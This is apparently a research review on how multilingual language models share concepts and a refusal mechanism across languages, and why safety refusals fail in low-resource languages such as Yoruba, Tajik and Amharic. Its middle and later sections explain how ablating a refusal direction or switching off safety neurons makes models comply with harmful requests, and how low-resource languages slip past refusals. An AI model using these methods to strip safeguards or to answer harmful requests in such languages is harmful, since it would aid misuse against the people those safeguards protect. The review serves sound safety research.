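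Their comparison with English is the most direct test of the translation account in an ordinary multilingual model. They inserted averages of hidden states from other languages, and also hidden states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If the shared space consisted of English words, the English states should have worked best. They did at first when the answer was in English, though the averages worked nearly as well. When the answer was in Chinese or Russian, the averages worked at least as well as the English states.

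Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some of the apparent gains came from resolving ambiguous words, not from better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". In ordinary translation the model sometimes chose "avocado", but with the averaged concept it chose "attorney", because few languages use one word for both. Some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues reported may have the same cause. This is still evidence of sharing, because averaging across languages can only settle the meaning of "avocat" if their hidden states are compatible.

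The model gained most from the averaged concepts when its output was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian, which roughly follows the languages' shares of the training data. In the last 10% of training, EuroLLM's developers added texts aligned across many languages instead of mainly with English, and translation improved, particularly in Russian, Polish, Finnish and Estonian. The model mostly failed to translate words for Swahili and Welsh, which were not in the training data. An early shared space evidently does not help with a language that the model has not learned to connect to it.

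### Larger models may separate languages more

Anthropic's finding that a larger model shares more features appears to conflict with *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, in which larger models relied less on English in their middle layers. That study also measured how much knowledge carried over from one language to another:

transfer from A to B = (questions right in both A and B) / (questions right in A)

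If a model answers 60 questions correctly in English and 45 of those correctly in Swahili, transfer from English to Swahili is 75%. In general, the more a model's middle layers favoured the question's language over English, the less knowledge transferred to that language from the others. On a commonsense test in ten languages, the correlation between the two was −0.9 or stronger in all three sizes of Qwen2.5. On a reading test in 122 languages, it was −0.5 in the smallest model and zero in the largest. The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to store the same knowledge separately in several languages.

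Another experiment used steering vectors made from 50 questions in English and the same questions in each other language. Steering towards English made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, and steering the opposite way made it worse. The larger models gained less.

These findings may be compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic counted the features that several languages use, whereas this study compared the probabilities of native and English words under the logit lens. A large model could share more concepts across languages and also encode the language more strongly, which would raise the probability of native words. But the hidden states suggest some real separation between languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the hidden states of most languages overlapped from layer 18 to layer 38, while in the 27B model they overlapped only partly, from layer 14 to layer 26, before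 grouping by language. Yoruba joined the others last in the 9B model and stayed somewhat apart in every layer. Anthropic compared only two models, so it is not yet clear whether sharing generally grows with model size.

### Negation across languages

Negation is a harder test than "book" or "lemon" because it is abstract and languages express it differently. French puts words on both sides of the verb, and Vietnamese puts one word before it. Brinkmann and colleagues found features for negation in their two models, but these were only weakly shared between languages. They did not test whether the features affected the output.

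Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" Is Not Lost in Translation*, ran that test on six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they contained a negation, and averaged the difference between the hidden states. Adding this direction while a model translated should turn "she will finish" into "she will not finish", and subtracting it should do the reverse. They counted a success only if the meaning flipped, the language was right, the text was coherent and the rest of the content was unchanged.

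A direction from one language usually worked in the others. Averaged over language pairs, it added negation in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model, and removed it at similar rates. Random directions almost never worked. The English direction also transferred to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, with success rates of at least 85% in the three models tested. In 44 translations from Chinese, the model had expressed the negation through a word such as "unwilling" instead of "not". Subtracting the direction reversed 68% of these cases, so it affects more than the word "not".

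Transfer was sometimes weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B, the French direction removed negation from only 43% of English sentences and 49% of Chinese ones. The study covers only translation, mostly into English. Its directions come from sentences with an explicit negative word, and it does not cover implicit negatives such as "fail" and "lack".

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), an earlier study that Nguyen and colleagues also mention, found that most features active in several languages don't have the same effect in each when researchers manipulate them. Counts of overlapping features, including those for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the models without English, may therefore overstate how much processing the languages share. In Gemma 3 4B, though, a single negation feature selected on English worked in at least 91% of cases in each of the four languages.

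### African languages in Gemma 4

Most of these experiments used languages with plenty of text. In *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, Said and Shock (2026) studied nine African languages in Gemma 4 31B, with Danish, Finnish and Quechua for comparison. They had Gemini 3 Pro translate 1,628 English sentences about cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half about African subjects and half about Western ones. For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state of the Western sentences from that of the African ones.

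At layer 19 of 60, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 among the African languages and 0.35 between the African and comparison languages. By the last sampled layer the gap had narrowed, with averages of 0.82 and 0.74. The similarity held across unrelated language families, between Niger-Congo languages such as Yoruba and Afro-Asiatic languages such as Hausa. Said and Shock call this a regional semantic hub, meaning only that these languages represent the contrast between African and Western subjects in a similar way, not that they share a general space of their own.

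If this pattern is real, the shared space could have regional structure, with some languages lying closer to each other than to English. The evidence so far is thin. No independent human reviewer checked the translations, and Said and Shock did not test whether the pattern affects what the model writes. They tested Aya Expanse 32B on only five African languages, and the difference passed their statistical threshold at 2 of 11 layers, compared with 8 of 12 in Gemma.

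In another test, which bears more directly on English, they trained a simple classifier on English hidden states to tell whether a sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark. They then applied it unchanged to sentences in the other languages, using names it had not seen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. At layer 19, the classifier was right for 71% of Danish sentences, 61% of Swahili ones, 54% of Amharic ones and 26% of Yoruba ones. The Yoruba sentences may contain the same information in a different form, or the translations may be poor. Either way, the distinction the classifier learned in English did not transfer to Yoruba, even in a 2026 model with 31 billion parameters.

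### What this settles

There is now strong evidence that models share concepts across the languages they know well. Researchers have used representations of nouns and negation from one set of languages to change what models write in another, which would work poorly if each language had an entirely separate space. This sharing does not require English, but English affects where the shared space lies and which language the model writes in by default. Both effects depend on how much English the model was trained on.

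This would explain a result from the refusal experiments that makes little sense if models simply translate into English. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse in French alone, refusals spread to the other European languages almost as well as after English training, whereas Latvian training worked badly. If the space is shared, refusals should spread from any language that is well connected to it. A language like Yoruba may be poorly connected, so the model could have the same concepts without a Yoruba request reliably activating them. None of these studies tested this with a harmful request, so we don't know whether requests in low-resource languages reliably activate concepts such as fraud.

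## Is there one refusal mechanism for all languages?

Languages in which a model already refuses reliably mostly share one refusal mechanism. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a single internal direction, calculated from English requests alone, controls a model's refusals in many other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked nearly as well. Ivanova later tested Tajik and Bashkir, for which very little text is available. The model she used seldom refuses in either language, and directions calculated from them have weak or erratic effects, but the English direction still controls the few refusals that occur. Such languages therefore seem to be poorly connected to a shared mechanism, and there is no sign that they have their own.

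### The refusal direction in English

The method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They gave chat models a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, and recorded the hidden states just after each instruction, where the model is about to answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

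r = (1/n) Σ h(harmful request) − (1/m) Σ h(harmless request)

where h is the hidden state, n is the number of harmful requests and m the number of harmless ones. Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being instructions in English, cancels out in the subtraction.

The difference between two averages shows only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues intervened to test whether r causes refusal. If a model needs r to refuse, deleting only the part of its hidden states that points along r should make it answer harmful requests. If r is enough to produce a refusal, adding r while the model processes a harmless request should make it refuse. Both predictions held in 13 open models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting r hardly changed most models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic, so the missing refusals were not a side effect of general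 damage.

Arditi and colleagues write that they don't know what the direction r represents in the model, and that it might be "harm" or "danger". In one example that fits this reading, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga when r was added, saying that yoga could be dangerous. But a model pushed into refusing still has to give a reason, and danger is probably the most common reason in its training examples. The experiments show that r controls refusal, as the control test for a value core requires, but they don't show whether r represents an evaluation of the request or only triggers refusal.

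### Different directions can have the same effect

Researchers have not settled how many directions refusal involves. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the single-direction finding with later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found several independent directions.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests that a model might turn down. Some sets concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others contained incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. However, adding any of the directions to the hidden states had almost the same effect. The model refused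 both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the two rates rose together.

Deleting a direction was more selective than adding one. Without the safety direction, the models refused few safety-related requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported ones. Adding a German direction may make a model refuse a Thai request even if the two languages represent refusal differently, because quite different directions can cause refusals. The evidence for a shared mechanism is much stronger if deleting the German direction removes the model's refusals in Thai.

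### Fourteen languages in PolyRefuse

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the English requests that Arditi's team had used into 13 other languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. The test set of the resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, contains 572 harmful requests in each language. They translated the models' answers back into English, and the WildGuard classifier labelled each as a refusal or not.

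The table gives compliance rates (the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse) for five of the languages. It also gives each language's separation score, which measures how distinct the hidden states of harmful requests are from those of harmless ones.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B | Separation | Gemma 2 9B | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
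| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Yoruba is far worse than any other language in all three models. Japanese and Korean come next, at 25.0% and 29.2% in Llama, although plenty of text is available in both. Llama complied with only 3.0% of the Dutch requests and 3.8% of the Russian ones, even though neither language was among the eight Meta covered in its safety tuning. These low rates are some evidence of cross-lingual transfer in a finished chatbot.

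Deleting the English refusal direction greatly raised compliance in every language in which the models had been refusing, and also in Yoruba, where Gemma's compliance rose from 57% to 87%. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests, because the English result alone could mean that refusal depends on English, in line with the idea that models translate everything into English internally. Each direction raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all the languages, including English. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The refusal mechanism, like the shared concept space, therefore doesn't depend on English input.

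The direction from Yoruba transferred poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak safety training in that language, and they claim universality only for "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model refuses robustly. They apply the term loosely, counting German, Chinese and Thai as safety-aligned even in Qwen2.5, which complied with 13.5% to 21.0% of harmful requests in those languages.

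### Parallel directions, but less distinct groups

Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were nearly parallel. Moving from "harmless" to "harmful" therefore changes the hidden state in about the same way whatever the language, which explains why the directions transfer so well even though refusals don't. In Llama, the directions were closest to parallel around layer 12 of 32.

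Two languages can share a refusal direction even if the model refuses less in one of them, as an invented example shows. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers and the model refuses when the first is above 2.5. Harmless English requests average (1, 0) and harmful ones (4, 0), so the refusal direction is the difference, (3, 0), and the model refuses the harmful requests. In another language, harmless requests average (0.5, 3) and harmful ones (1.5, 3). The refusal direction is (1, 0), parallel to the English one, with a cosine similarity of 1. But the harmful requests average only 1.5 on the first number, so the model answers them.

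Wang and colleagues argue that something like this happens outside English, because the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart. They measure this with the silhouette score, the separation score in the table. For each request, let a be its average distance from other requests of the same kind and b its average distance from requests of the other kind. The score is

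s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all requests. It is close to 1 when the two kinds form tight, distant groups and close to 0 when they overlap. English has the highest score in all three models. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the harmless group and the group that they refused.

But the scores don't explain why Llama and Qwen refuse far less often in Yoruba than in any other language, since both models have better separation in Yoruba than in German, Chinese or Thai. Only Gemma fits the explanation, with both its lowest separation and its highest compliance in Yoruba. In the example above, separation is the distance between the two groups, but refusal depends on whether the harmful group passes the threshold, so a language could have two distinct groups that both fall short of it.

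Another of Wang's experiments suggests that the models are often close to refusing the requests they answer. They took harmful requests that the models had answered in German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese, and shifted their hidden states by the average difference between refused and answered requests. The models then refused at least 75% of them in every case. Some of these percentages come from very few requests, since Gemma had answered only about eight of the German ones. The experiment did not include Yoruba, where the problem is largest.

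### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse that is clearly low-resource. In October 2026, Ivanova therefore added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Bashkir is a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers, mostly in the Russian region of Bashkortostan. The compliance rates and separation scores were:

| Language | Resource class | Compliance rate | Separation |
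|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The scores mean, roughly, that a typical English request was about 55% farther from requests of the other kind than from its own kind, while in Bashkir the difference was about 5%. Languages with lower separation had higher compliance here, unlike in Wang's results for Llama and the smaller Qwen. The order of the languages also follows resource class, though Belarusian may benefit from its closeness to Russian, which has much more training text.

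Adding the English refusal direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova describes the effect as weakest in Tajik, but compliance fell by 53% relative to its original level in both Bashkir and Tajik. The model can evidently refuse in these languages when the refusal signal is added artificially. The study tested only harmful requests, so it is unknown how well the model would still answer harmless ones, which models usually refuse more often when a refusal direction is added.

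### Correcting for the ceiling

Deleting a refusal direction can raise compliance only as far as 100%. In English, where Qwen starts at 4.9%, there is a lot of room for an increase. In Tajik it starts at 92.0%, so even a direction that controlled every refusal could add only 8 points. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change by the room available:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Deleting the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.247 to 0.998. The score is 0.751 / 0.753, or about 0.997, so nearly all refusals disappeared. Deleting Bashkir's own direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.722. The score is −0.157 / 0.121, or about −1.3, so the model refused more often after losing its supposed refusal direction.

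These are the scores for all 16 combinations, from Ivanova's compliance rates:

| Direction from | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Deleting the Tajik direction left compliance with Tajik requests unchanged at 92.0%. Without the correction for compliance before deletion, the direction would look very effective. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusals in any language, and that universality is a matter of degree.

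Her own figures for Tajik show that this claim is too strong. Deleting the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, and both increases are much larger than the measurement uncertainty. The Tajik direction therefore contains part of the shared refusal signal, and deleting it has the most effect in languages where the model would otherwise refuse.

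The correction also makes small differences look large. In Tajik, the denominator is 0.08, so each percentage point of compliance changes the score by 0.125. Ivanova's 95% confidence interval for the Tajik direction on Tajik requests runs from 89.9% to 94.1%, so the score could be anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.26. Scores also cannot rise above 1 but can fall below −1. In Bashkir, the largest possible rise of 12 points would score 1, while the actual fall of 16 points scored −1.3.

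That fall is still real, because the confidence interval for compliance after deletion (68.4% to 76.1%) is well below 87.9%. Perhaps the Bashkir direction includes something that the model uses to understand or write Bashkir. Deleting the direction might then produce confused answers that WildGuard misclassifies as refusals.

### One model and machine-translated requests

Ivanova tested only Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024. Compliance in Yoruba ranged from 56.6% to 82.9% across the three models that Wang and colleagues tested, so the figures for Tajik and Bashkir could also differ considerably in another model. These tests require access to a model's hidden states, so nobody outside the companies can run them on closed commercial models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for such models.

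Both multilingual studies also rely on machine translation. Wang and colleagues translated the test requests back into English and scored how close each was in meaning to the original, with 100 meaning identical. Dutch scored 91.4, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. Ivanova checked her translations by hand, using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Russian is a good guide to Belarusian, as Farsi is to the closely related Tajik. She says she is least confident about Bashkir.

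If translation garbled a request, the model might not recognise it as harmful, and its harmless answer would then count as compliance. Garbled requests would also add noise to the averages that define the refusal direction, which could make the Bashkir direction look nearly perpendicular to the English one even if the model treated clear Bashkir requests much like English ones. At layer 30, where Ivanova calculated the English direction, the cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from measuring every language at the layer that works best for English.

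### What "universal" can mean

Wang's claim that safety-aligned languages share a refusal direction is not circular, even if "safety-aligned" only means that the model refuses in that language. A model might have learned a separate refusal habit for each language, in which case deleting the English direction would have left its refusals in Korean or Arabic intact.

Bashkir and Tajik could fail as sources of a refusal direction even if they share a refusal mechanism with other languages. The direction is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, so if the model rarely refuses in Tajik, that difference will have little to do with refusal. If Tajik had a separate mechanism, its refusals should persist after the English direction is deleted. Instead, deleting that direction cut the share of refused requests from 8.0% to 0.9% in Tajik and from 12.1% to 2.3% in Bashkir. On this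 evidence, deleting the English direction removes refusals in nearly all languages, but many languages don't activate it reliably.

### A shared signal with separate later steps

Even a shared direction may be only one step in producing a refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They calculated a "harm axis" from harmful and harmless requests, much as Arditi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction. In the middle of the model, the English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with those for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The English axis was also much longer, so the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests more strongly in English.

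To test whether the axis affects refusals, they strengthened it while the model answered in the five Indian languages. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. An equally strong push in a random direction made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. This is better evidence of a shared judgement than Ivanova's addition test, because the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

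The change in the hidden states that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm axis and largest in the last layers. The languages also used different parts of the model in those layers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to whether a request was harmful. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in the middle of the model, but at most two in the last layer.

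The study suggests that this split could explain why refusals fail in some languages, but does not show that it causes the failures. The same loss of overlap appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. If this explanation is right, these models recognise harm using a representation shared across languages, but turn that recognition into a refusal partly through separate mechanisms.

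Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, found a similar change with depth in three models from the same families Wang's team used. For each of eight languages, they used sparse autoencoders to find the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a safe one. Languages shared few of these features in the early layers and more in the middle ones. In the last third, English shared the least with other languages in all three models.

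Differences between layers may explain why the English direction transfers successfully despite this. In Llama and Gemma, the refusal directions for different languages are most alike in the middle layers, where the languages also share the most features. Five features per language is also a small sample, and a direction that averages over the whole hidden state may capture similarities that the top five miss.

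Upadhyaya and Sikdar also tested whether safety features can be changed without affecting the answer's language. They replaced the Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones while the models answered Vietnamese requests. Harmful answers became slightly less common in all three models. Llama continued to write in Vietnamese, but Qwen largely stopped, and the share of its text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In Qwen, at least, the features that help make an answer safe also help determine its language.

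## Why do harmful requests in low-resource languages fail to trigger refusal?

A model that writes a competent scam letter in Swahili must have understood the request, so poor comprehension can't explain the most dangerous failures. Either the model did not recognize that the request was harmful, or it recognized the harm and answered anyway. Experiments from 2026 found evidence for both. They also found that adjusting less than 1% of a model's weights can make it refuse far more often in Bengali and Swahili, but this doesn't show which of the two failures the training fixed.

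### Three points at which a refusal can fail

*Jailbroken* (2023) proposed that safety training can fail through mismatched generalisation, when it does not extend to an area where the model is capable. Low-resource languages are a natural case, since a model can learn some Swahili from web text without learning to refuse in it. *Jailbroken* argues that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model itself, and that scaling alone won't achieve this. A larger model would learn more Swahili from the same web text, so it could give better answers to harmful Swahili requests while its refusals stayed tied to English.

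Mismatched generalisation describes the gap but doesn't locate it in the model. A refusal could fail at three points:

- Comprehension failure: the model does not work out what the request asks for.
- Recognition failure: the model understands the request but does not register it as harmful.
- Action failure: the model registers the harm, but the signal does not reach whatever produces a refusal.

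Failures of understanding, recognition and action correspond to failing the concept, evaluation and control tests for a value core. Mismatched generalisation happens when a model's safety training doesn't extend as far as its abilities. Only recognition and action failures count as this, because a model that can't understand Swahili lacks the ability to begin with.

Models seem to represent harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared hidden states at the last token of an instruction with those at the formatting markers that follow it and signal the end of the user's message. At the last token, the hidden states formed groups according to whether the instruction was harmful, while at the markers they formed groups according to whether the model refused. Removing the markers reduced the share of harmful instructions that Llama 3 8B refused from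 96.0% to 58.9%. The two groupings did not always match closely, so a model can represent an instruction as harmful and still follow it.

### Requests that the model misunderstands

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured comprehension by testing whether models could recover the goal of each request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Small models evidently often fail to understand requests in lower-resource languages.

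The models gave harmful responses less often in the lower-resource languages, at an average rate of 52.7% compared with 64.3% in English. When they understood the request, the rate was about the same, at 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. When they misunderstood it, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages. The models did not refuse more often in the lower-resource languages, but they more often failed to produce a usable answer. Misunderstanding a request can therefore explain why a model doesn't refuse it, but it also tends to make any harmful answer less usable.

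The models still gave harmful answers to over half of the requests whose goal they could not identify. The comprehension test may have been too strict, or a model may be able to identify the subject of a request without identifying its purpose, which would make it hard to separate comprehension from recognition. The models also answered most of the harmful requests in English, so there were few English refusals that translation could remove.

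### Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes

To see whether a model registers harm, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states. If a probe trained on English can pick out harmful requests in Swahili, the model presumably marks harm in a similar way in both languages. Earlier work in 2026 had found that such probes worked almost as well in low-resource languages as in English. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) repeated the test with harmless prompts that are harder to tell from harmful ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score about 0.5:

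| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The average drop was 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have done no better than chance. Results were similar in a second family of models, where Telugu fell from 0.977 to 0.804.

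A probe can pass the easy test by detecting a topic such as weapons or drugs, but to pass the hard test it must detect something closer to what makes a request harmful. Much of that seems to be missing in Amharic, which is the best evidence for recognition failure. However, the probe is built to detect harm in the form it takes in English, so an Amharic request could carry a signal of harm in another form. If the model learned to refuse from English examples, though, that signal might not trigger a refusal.

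### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) argue for action failure in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built a dataset called LoDNA from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a responsible model should decline. They translated the questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected these literal versions. The native speakers then rewrote each question to sound more natural in their own communities while keeping the harmful intent. If models rely on literal English phrasing to spot harm, they should find it harder to spot in the rewritten questions.

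Oppong and colleagues gave these questions to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At layer 16 they calculated the refusal direction in English, r_E, and in each African language, r_L, and then measured how much of the English direction each r_L retained:

retained signal = (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

If the harmful and harmless requests differed in Twi exactly as they do in English, the result would be 100%. It is 0% if the two directions are perpendicular, and negative if the Twi direction points partly the opposite way. These are the results for the literal versions:

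| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve figures are below 10%. Cultural rephrasing made little difference, changing the retained signal by at most 3.2 percentage points.

The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the retained signal is about 0.27, or (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E) = 4.73 / 17.32. The retained signal equals the cosine similarity of the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. The cosine similarity is 0.46, so the Swahili direction must be about 59% as long as the English one. In Llama, harmful and harmless Swahili requests are therefore closer together than English ones, and the difference between them points only partly in the same direction as in English.

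In the other eleven cases, the same calculation gives lengths between 28% and 60% of the English length. The models represent harmful and harmless requests differently in these languages, but the difference is almost unrelated to the English refusal direction.

The English probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in English, but usually assigned a low probability of harm to the harmful requests in Hausa and Twi. They assigned higher probabilities to the harmful Swahili requests in Llama and Mistral, even though the Swahili direction in Mistral points slightly away from the English one. So a probe can evidently respond to a request that carries none of the English refusal signal.

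Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not route them to the safety mechanisms. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes the same claim in its title and tests a way of making refusals more selective.

### Does similarity show understanding?

The main evidence that the models understood the requests is that the literal and rephrased versions had very similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. But a model can represent two sentences similarly because they contain nearly the same words. In one Swahili pair about a fake bank account, the versions differ only in the word for "fake", with "feki" in place of "bandia". The calculation also subtracts the same average for harmless requests from both versions, which makes the results more alike.

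The models' outputs suggest that they often did not understand the requests. Qwen mistook a Twi request for Wolof and replied in French. In Amharic, Mistral produced strings that are not words. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili answer, in which Mistral offered to find a buyer for stolen goods, as proof that the model clearly understood the request and that the only failure was in triggering refusal. But in a note beside this example in their appendix, they describe Mistral's understanding of the rephrased request as limited and say that it failed to understand the literal one.

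The choice of harmless text could also distort the directions. The harmless examples came from a collection of translated sentences for Twi, a general instruction dataset for Hausa and Swahili, and a third source for English. Part of each direction may therefore reflect the difference between questions and ordinary sentences, or between two styles of translation, rather than between harmful and harmless text.

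The table also covers only layer 16. Ivanova found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions were closest to the English one at different depths, so a low figure at one layer does not rule out a stronger signal at another. Oppong and colleagues followed some other measures across layers, and these changed considerably. A comparison with a language in which the models refuse reliably would have helped to show how low 10% is. The researchers write that no suitable language exists for models of this size, but Thai would have served for Llama 3.1, since Wang and colleagues found that it refuses most harmful requests in Thai.

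All of these measures concern hidden states. For behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that an answer would begin with one of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry". It averaged about 1%, but it doesn't follow the hidden-state results:

| Language | Refusal probability, literal | Refusal probability, rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 3.57% | 3.95% |
| Twi | 0.23% | 0.23% |
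| Swahili | 0.22% | 0.24% |
| Amharic | 0.18% | 0.16% |

Hausa has the highest probability of refusal, although it retained almost none of the English signal in any model. The refusal probabilities are averages over models, so they could hide a higher rate for Swahili in Llama. They also don't count refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language.

Oppong and colleagues show that harmful requests in these languages seldom activate the English refusal direction at the layer they examined. Because they measured activations only at the final token of each request, they can't tell whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it but fails to refuse. They describe their evidence as correlational and recommend activation patching as a next step.

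### Switching off safety neurons

Two other studies changed the models' internals directly. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons, units that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They searched the attention part of each layer, which mixes information between positions. For each language, they used 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers, switched off one unit at a time, and measured how much the output changed. They kept the 3% of units in each layer that mattered most for harmful requests, then dropped any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary ones. Over 90% of the two lists overlapped, so few units remained.

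Switching off these units raised Llama 3.1 8B's average harmful-response rate across languages from 30.2% to 67.0% on AdvBench-x, a translated version of the 520 instructions that Yong, Menghini and Bach had used on GPT-4. Switching off the same number of random units raised it only to 31.5%.

The units that a language shares with English make up under 0.3% of the total. Switching off only those raised Llama's rate in the other languages from 34.3% to 40.7%, and Qwen3 8B's from 18.1% to 27.6%. Switching off random units again had almost no effect. Overall, switching off the shared units raised the rates by 6 to 12 percentage points, while switching off each language's full set raised them by 26 to 37. These results show that the shared units matter, but they don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that languages other than English have no defences of their own and rely strictly on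 the units they share with it.

### From neurons to pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a refusal depends on neurons acting together across layers. The study covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Thai, Swahili, Hungarian, Afrikaans, Italian and Nepali. Like Zhang and colleagues, it contrasts English with "non-high-resource" languages, a group that includes Chinese. It examines the same kind of neuron that Li and colleagues studied for toxicity, which has a key and a value.

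They first selected safety neurons by estimating how much each neuron contributed to writing a refusal. As in the earlier study, they excluded neurons that also mattered for ordinary answers. They then used two methods to look for connections between safety neurons in neighbouring layers.

The first method finds pairs of neurons that tend to be active on the same harmful requests. If the neurons are active on shares p₁ and p₂ of the requests, and both are active on a share p₁₂, the strength of the association is

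φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two neurons are each active on half of the requests, both would be active on 25% of them by chance, and φ would be 0. If both are active on 45%, φ is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8. The researchers accepted values as low as 0.02, which in this example means both are active on 25.5% of requests, but they also required the association to be statistically significant and stronger on harmful requests than on ordinary ones.

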